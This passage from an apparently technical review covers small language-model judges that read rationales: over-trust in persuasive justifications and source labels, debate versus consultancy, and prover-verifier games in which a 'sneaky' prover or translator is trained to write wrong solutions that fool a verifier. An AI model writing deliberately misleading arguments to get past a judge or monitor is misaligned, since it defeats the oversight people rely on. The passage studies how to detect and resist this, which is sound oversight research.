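threshold = ½ [z(1 − false acceptance rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge with higher sensitivity is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a judge with a lower threshold accepts answers more readily.

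Cai and colleagues tested 14 prompted judges on questions about images, with 96 wrong and 84 right answers. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plain justification for each answer after the answer was fixed, much as a generator writes a rationale for an assigned label. With these justifications, the average false acceptance rate rose from 57.6% to 70.3%, and the average false rejection rate fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. The judges' threshold for accepting an answer fell by 0.39 on average, with no clear change in sensitivity. Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

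The same formulas help explain the results on Natural Questions. When the judges were shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, Qwen3-8B's threshold for accepting an answer fell from −0.50 to −1.39, while Claude's rose from −0.37 to 0.64. Sensitivity fell from 1.02 to 0.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude, but both drops are small enough to be chance. The main effect of the reasoning was that Qwen3-8B accepted answers more readily and Claude less readily.

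Judges seem to respond to what an explanation says about the item. When Cai and colleagues used explanations with no specific content, judges became slightly stricter. Explanations borrowed from other items, much as in a shuffling test, raised the false rejection rate by 30.7 points. Texts written to persuade misled the judges no more on average than plain justifications did, though deliberate manipulation is still a risk.

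The effect was largest in open models. Plain justifications raised the false acceptance rate of Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest judge, from 33% to 73%. The rate fell for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, so over-trust isn't inevitable in newer large models. But GPT-5.6 Luna became more accepting on a separate set of images.

### Labels that say who wrote a text

A judge can also give a text too much credit because of its supposed source. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, six prompted judges compared pairs of answers with made-up source labels. They tended to favour a human author over a language model and a language model over an unknown source. On factual questions, where the labels also included experts, they favoured experts over other people.

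Date labels also had a large effect. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled new and the other old than when the labels were reversed. Its explanations never mentioned the dates, so asking a judge to explain its verdict is not a reliable way to detect this problem.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges of paired summaries that differed mainly in wording. It first gave the judges false labels for the kind of program that wrote each summary, then the true ones. Between 76% and 85% of verdicts changed after the correction. This figure may overstate the influence of the labels, because the false labels alone barely moved verdicts towards the summaries they favoured. Some judges may have been reacting to the correction itself. The study gives no confidence intervals.

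A preliminary verdict resembles a source label because it marks one rationale as a larger model's choice. If a persuasive rationale misleads the larger model, the small judge receives both the bad argument and a verdict favouring it. A developer should therefore measure over-trust with and without the preliminary verdict.

### What is known about fine-tuned judges

The main gap in this evidence is that it covers only prompted judges, not fine-tuned ones. Tu and colleagues also required their judges to give a verdict without reasoning first, so the results may overstate over-trust in large models that check an answer before judging it. This second limitation matters less for a small encoder, which outputs a label directly.

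Fine-tuning could reduce over-trust or increase it. With per-label rationales, every training item includes an argument for a wrong label, and training penalises the judge for choosing that label. But the judge may learn to detect wrong arguments by how one generator usually phrases them, which won't help when a wrong argument sounds like a correct one.

Direct tests of over-trust are scarce, and none of the studies described here takes a small judge fine-tuned to read rationales and compares its false acceptance rates with and without them. The ablations in ExplainHM and CRAVE compare overall accuracy, which can hide over-trust.

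The nearest evidence comes from judges that compare two answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) added irrelevant cues to pairs of answers and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Four fine-tuned judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters lost 24% to 42% of their correct verdicts, while two prompted Qwen models of similar size lost 22% and 27%. When the worse answer used more confident wording, the fine-tuned judges lost 26% to 68%, and the Qwen models lost 18% and 23%.

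The judges started from different base models, so these figures don't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness. One judge, JudgeLM-7B, was right on only 53.4% of the original pairs, so many of its correct verdicts were probably guesses that any change could reverse. Seven reward models, which are also fine-tuned but output only a score, were less affected by confident wording, losing 6% to 28%. The two most robust came from a series trained on large, carefully filtered datasets, so training data may matter more than whether a judge is fine-tuned.

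*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) tested fine-tuned judges on pairs in which the wrong answer was better written. PandaLM-7B and Prometheus-7B chose the right answer between 16.5% and 42.6% of the time, depending on the test set, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The gains in consistency that Feng and colleagues found for M-Prometheus don't show whether it over-trusts persuasive rationales, because a consistent judge can accept the same bad argument every time.

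### Measuring over-trust in a tuned judge

A judge that must choose between two labels can't accept both, so its false acceptance rate is hard to compare with the figures above. A developer can solve this by training a version that accepts or rejects one proposed label at a time.

1. Turn each held-out item into one test case per label, each with its rationale. With two labels, exactly half of the cases propose the right one, so a judge that accepts everything gets only 50%.
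2. Train the judge on cases from other items, leaving out the rationale in a random half of them so that a missing rationale isn't unfamiliar input.
3. Run the trained judge on every test case with and without the rationale. Report false acceptance and false rejection separately, since overall accuracy can hide a change in both.
4. Check the rise in false acceptances with a paired test. Suppose that the judge accepts 100 of 500 wrong labels without rationales and 160 with them, an over-trust of 12 points. If it accepts 85 only with the rationale and 25 only without it, z = (85 − 25) / √(85 + 25) = 5.7, which is far beyond chance.
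5. Compare the judge's probabilities as well as its verdicts. Calculate how often a random right label gets a higher probability than a random wrong one, with and without rationales. If this figure stays the same while acceptance rises, the developer can correct the problem by setting a stricter threshold on separate data. If it falls, the rationales have made the judge worse at telling right from wrong, and changing the threshold won't repair that.
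6. Repeat the test with neutral background texts of the same length, to check whether any added text has the same effect. Then use rationales from a stronger generator, because a judge that resists the current one may not resist its replacement.

With more wrong labels, the test can detect smaller effects. If the rationale changes the verdict on 15% of the wrong labels, a five-point rise needs about 230 of them to reach significance. A test set of 350 memes, each with one right and one wrong label, is therefore large enough to detect a five-point rise, but not a rise of two or three points.

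This version of the judge reads one rationale at a time, so the developer should also test the judge that will be used. If that judge reads both rationales together, the developer can count how often it picks the wrong label with no rationales, with only the rationale for the wrong label, and with both. Its training must include all three kinds of input. The difference between the last two counts shows how much the opposing rationale reduces these errors.

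## Reducing over-trust with opposing arguments and adversarial training

Developers have three main ways to make a judge less likely to accept persuasive mistakes. They can show it an argument for the other side, train it on misleading rationales, or let it decline to answer. Systems that generate a rationale for each label, such as ExplainHM, already show the judge opposing arguments. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from research on how a weak judge, human or machine, can supervise a stronger model.

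### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks one. Researchers usually have the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agrees is right only 50% of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared the two on questions about science-fiction stories. The models that argued had the full story, but the judges saw only their arguments and quotations. A program checked the quotations against the text. The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent.

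| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each and keeping the one that another model rated highest. More persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where the selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones.

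In the earlier results, DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled almost every judge, but those judges read only one side. A strong generator may mislead judges less if it also has to write the opposing argument.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debate also beat consultancy on all nine tasks, which ranged from reading comprehension to mathematics. In one comparison, the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen, and judges found it about equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

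### Arguments that never answer each other

Debaters can reply to each other, but per-label rationales can't. It therefore matters whether judges benefit from the replies or simply from having both sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these effects. They trained Llama 3 8B to argue about the same kind of story and tested four arrangements on 433 questions:

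- Single consultancy: the judge reads a case for one answer.
- Ensembled consultancy: the judge assesses a case for each answer separately, and the two results are averaged.
- Double consultancy: the judge reads both cases together, but neither side has seen the other's.
- Debate: the judge reads both cases, and each side's second speech can answer the other's first.

Double consultancy closely resembles ExplainHM's joined input, and ensembled consultancy resembles CRAVE's separate pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The harder questions are those on which the debating model, before it was trained to win, preferred to defend the wrong answer.

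| Arrangement | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Double consultancy | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and reading two independent arguments together accounted for seven of those points. The other two probably don't come from replies either, because judges were just as accurate on debates where each side gave only one speech and couldn't reply.

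Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from how the models trained. The debaters, who learned to win against an opponent, quoted almost twice as many words from the story by the end of training as at the start. The consultants, who learned to persuade the judge unopposed, came to quote less, and their second speeches mostly repeated the quotations from their first.

Given these results, a developer using per-label rationales can probably skip a round of replies, which would add two generator calls per item. The results also favour putting both rationales in one input, whereas CRAVE did better with separate pairs. But CRAVE's joined text had to fit into 512 tokens, while the judge here, GPT-4-Turbo, accepts far longer inputs. A small judge with a longer input limit might also do better with both rationales in one text.

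### Training a judge on transcripts

At first, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half of the time. It must therefore have accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers, and more if it rejected any right ones.

Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier studies. The labels were the verdicts and confidence levels of the judges in those studies, and about 10% of the verdicts may have been wrong. The tuned judge was more accurate on held-out transcripts of both kinds, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. It sided with the fully trained consultant 50% of the time and was about 68% accurate, which implies that it accepted roughly 32% of the wrong answers and rejected the same share of the right ones.

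Fewer than 2,000 examples can thus be enough to train a judge to resist a one-sided argument, even if some of the labels are wrong. The wrong labels could still do disproportionate harm. If the earlier judges erred mainly when a wrong argument was persuasive, a new judge trained on their verdicts would learn to fall for the same kind of argument. A developer who has true labels should use those instead.

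GPT-4-Turbo is far larger than the judges in ExplainHM or CRAVE, and it may need fewer examples than they would. The test also covered only one kind of question.

### Smaller judges in debates

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on disputed claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued each side and could cite both reliable and unreliable websites. With debate, Qwen2.5-7B was 70.7% accurate, about the same as GPT-4o as the judge (69.8%). With consultancy, its accuracy was 19 percentage points lower, close to guessing.

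Rahman and colleagues also varied the strength of the consultant. A strong consultant influenced GPT-4o more than a weak one did, but the two influenced Qwen2.5-7B equally. The small judge apparently responded more to whether a consultant argued for an answer than to how well it argued. Debate helps such a judge by removing that cue, since each answer has a debater arguing for it.

People can also be argued out of a correct answer. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a person who had started with the right one, and about half of those people changed their minds.

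### When a critic helps

In the most recent of these experiments, the judge has all the information it needs to check the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the judge sees arguments only from the proposer.

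The test problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The table shows how much debate changed each judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy, and how many of the problems each judge could solve alone.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by the judge alone (%) | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
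|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

The numbers in the names of the Qwen and gpt-oss models give their size in billions of parameters. Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models. The first gain depends partly on the prompt and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one. Neither of the small changes in the table is statistically significant.

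Where debate helped, it mostly reduced over-trust. The judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while their false rejection rate stayed about the same.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic must recognise wrong solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings that didn't benefit. Their critics were no better than the unaided judges, and the judges checked less once a critic was present, mostly summarising its opinion instead of testing it. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

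The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish them as a rule. They still give reason for caution about small judges, because an encoder such as RoBERTa can't write out its own check and so may struggle to meet the second condition.

As in the story experiments, replies after the first critique added almost nothing. In the three pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether they read the whole debate or only the opening positions.

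Unlike a rationale, the critic also chooses its side, so its agreement or disagreement is itself a verdict, much like the preliminary verdict in ExplainHM. In the pairings that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so much of the gain may come from adopting the critic's verdict. A generator instructed to argue for every label gives the judge no such signal, but a developer could add one by asking a large model to look for mistakes in each rationale and allowing it to report none.

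### Training against a model that tries to mislead

Opposing arguments protect a judge only if it can identify the wrong one. It can be trained to do this on rationales written to deceive it. A persuasive rationale about the right item is much harder to reject than NILE's negative examples, which were taken from other items and so mention the wrong things.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, generate such texts automatically. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school-level maths problems, and a small model, the verifier, scores them. The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Training runs in rounds:

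1. The verifier trains on a set of right and wrong solutions with known labels.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains in both roles, using the verifier's scores as part of its reward.
3. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the verifier's training set. Both models return to their starting parameters, and the next round begins.

The verifier and the prover train on different problems. If V is the score that the verifier gives a solution, its loss for a pair of solutions to the same problem is

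loss = −ln σ(V(right solution) − V(wrong solution)) + λ × average of V²

where σ turns the difference into a probability. If the right solution scores 1.5 and the wrong one 0.5, the first term is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. The second term, with its small weight λ, keeps the scores close to zero.

For the prover, the system first subtracts the average score of all the solutions that it wrote for the same problem in the same role. If V′ is the result, then

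reward = V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role

reward = −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A wrong solution with a V′ of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the sneaky prover's reward and subtracts 0.8 from the helpful prover's. An unconvincing solution subtracts 1 from either prover's reward, so both have to learn to write convincing solutions.

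In theory, this game can produce a verifier that accepts every solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong one. The proof assumes that the prover could be any function from problems to solutions and that both sides play perfectly, which real models don't.

Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers, using three different rewards. They report a verifier's size only as a fraction of the prover's, measured by pretraining compute. A verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood all three attacks after the initial round, within a limit of 8,000 steps. Against one a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the attacks still succeeded until the fourth round.

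A verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover made training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

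The game also affected how accurately people judged solutions. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one. In later rounds, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The sneaky prover's mistakes had become subtler. In one solution, the only flaw was an equation that mistranslated the problem's wording.

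### The legibility tax

A prover trained only to get the right answer became more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. The accuracy that a model gives up to keep its solutions easy to check is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points in the 2024 experiment, where the helpful prover reached 60% accuracy and the prover trained only for correctness reached 80%.

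Kim and Lee divide the work to avoid losing accuracy when solutions are made easier to check. They train a solver only to find the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and its reward depends on keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes convincing arguments for wrong ones.

They used Llama 2 7B for the solver and the translators, and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 maths problems.

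| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison may understate how well the ordinary game performs, because its prover had no space to reason before writing its solution. The evidence on checkability is more limited than in the 2024 study. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee report only those two rounds. They also didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check. An even smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, brought little visible improvement in the solutions.

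### Adapting the game to rationales

The version with a translator is close to the design of a rationale-reading judge. The translator argues for an answer it is given, just as a generator argues for a given label, and the sneaky translator corresponds to a generator that has to defend a wrong label. The game needs true answers, which labelled training items supply.

Training the generator would be expensive, but a developer could borrow Khan and colleagues' method of selecting persuasive arguments:

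1. Split the training items into two halves and train the judge on the first.
2. For each item in the second half, generate several rationales for every label. Keep the one for each label that most raises the judge's probability of that label.
3. Retrain the judge from its starting parameters on the old and new rationales together.
4. Repeat with the halves exchanged, until newly selected rationales on held-out items no longer raise the false acceptance rate.

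The judge should select rationales only for items it hasn't trained on, because it may have memorised the labels of the others. The developer should select rationales for right labels in the same way as rationales for wrong ones. Otherwise, the judge could learn to recognise the wrong rationales by their style.

Kirchner and colleagues appear to have run into this problem when they used a different reward that put fitting the role ahead of being convincing. The sneaky prover didn't consistently take longer to fool the verifier as training went on. They think this happened because the two provers quickly settled into distinct styles, so the verifier could tell right answers from wrong ones without learning to check anything.

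Selection leaves the generator unchanged, so there is no legibility tax. Writing the training rationales takes more compute, four times as much if the developer generates four versions of each. Rationales for new items take the same compute as before. The main limit is that the judge trains only against rationales this generator can write.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge that is unsure can pass an item to a person. This works only if the judge's confidence is informative. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the items to which it gives 80% confidence. The Brier score measures this together with the judge's ability to separate easy items from hard ones:

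Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always reports 50% scores 0.25.

The right threshold depends on costs. If a mistake costs m and a human review costs r, the system should pass on an item when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review:

(1 − confidence) × m > r

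If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the system should pass on every item with a confidence below 75%.

The table shows a hypothetical judge on 1,000 items, first with ordinary rationales and then with more persuasive ones. Its answers stay the same, and the only change is that its confidence in 60 wrong answers rises from 60% to 95%.

| Confidence | Ordinary: items | Ordinary: right | Persuasive: items | Persuasive: right |
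|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 560 | 475 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 300 | 240 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 140 | 120 |

The judge is right on 835 of 1,000 items, or 83.5%. With ordinary rationales, a 75% confidence threshold raises its accuracy to 89.4%, as it answers 800 items and gets 715 right. With persuasive rationales, the threshold fails because the arguments that mislead the judge also raise its confidence. It answers 860 items and still gets 715 right, so its accuracy is 83.1%, slightly lower than without a threshold, and the reviewers spend most of their time on answers that were already correct.

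In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were right 88% of the time. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75% left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%, which removed about two thirds of the mistakes. Accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy at every confidence threshold.

Rahman and colleagues measured people's confidence before and after hearing the arguments. Debate improved the Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After consultancy, people would have scored better by reporting 50% every time. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 who started with a wrong answer and kept it, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate. Abstention therefore works better when combined with opposing arguments than when it replaces them.

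How the judge reports its confidence also matters. When Arnesen and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to state its confidence as a percentage, it was overconfident. The best-calibrated estimates came from the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the two debaters' names. A small classifier already produces probabilities for its labels, but the developer still has to compare them with the classifier's accuracy on held-out items. Those items should include persuasive rationales for wrong labels, or the developer will set the confidence threshold too low for the cases that matter most.

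Agreement among several judges is another possible measure of confidence. Combining judges can also improve accuracy, though the gain may be modest. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, trained 17 copies of the smallest GPT-2 model on different samples of the same data to recognise correct answers to science questions. The combined models were 68.9% accurate, compared with 66.1% for a single model. However, judges given the same misleading rationale may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then give false confidence.

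A judge that reads only the item would give a more useful second opinion, because a rationale can't mislead it. The system could decline to decide any item where the two judges disagree. But they will also disagree when a rationale supplies a fact that the item-only judge lacked, which is when rationales are most valuable.

### Judges that can't solve the problem themselves

The main objection to these remedies is that a judge that can't solve a problem can't assess arguments about it either. This objection is more serious when the judge lacks skill than when it lacks information, because an argument can supply a missing fact, but an unskilled judge may not be able to follow the argument at all.

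Kenton and colleagues tested both situations, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters. In three of their tasks, the judge couldn't see an article that contained the answer. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, nothing was hidden from the judge, so a weaker judge lacked only skill or knowledge. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article.

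| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain | Debate is worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate is better | Debate is slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate is better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate is better | Debate is worse |

The objection is largely right about these judges. Debate reliably gave all but the weakest judges information they lacked, but it did little to make up for missing skill. Judges who relied on debate because the article was hidden also did worse than judges who were given the article. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models would benefit more from debate after some fine-tuning on it, since they are usually trained to answer questions directly.

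Elasky and colleagues' results show that the objection doesn't always hold. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, yet a critic raised its macro-F1 by 14 points, while Qwen3-4B could solve 52% of its programming tasks and gained nothing from one. The pairings differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but solving a problem and checking a criticism are clearly different abilities. A puzzle's rule may be very hard to find, but once a critic points to a grid square that breaks the proposed rule, the judge only has to check that square.

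Rationales are therefore most likely to help a small judge when they reduce a hard question to something it can check. This is often possible in fact-checking, because the judge mainly lacks information. But in the story experiments, a program had verified the quotations, and Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is right. A system like CRAVE could add a similar check by marking every quotation that matches a retrieved passage.

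In the Everest example, that check would confirm the figures in both rationales, but the judge would still have to find the mistake on its own. The smallest judge in the debate experiments described here had 4 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as ExplainHM's judge, and its critic did not help it.
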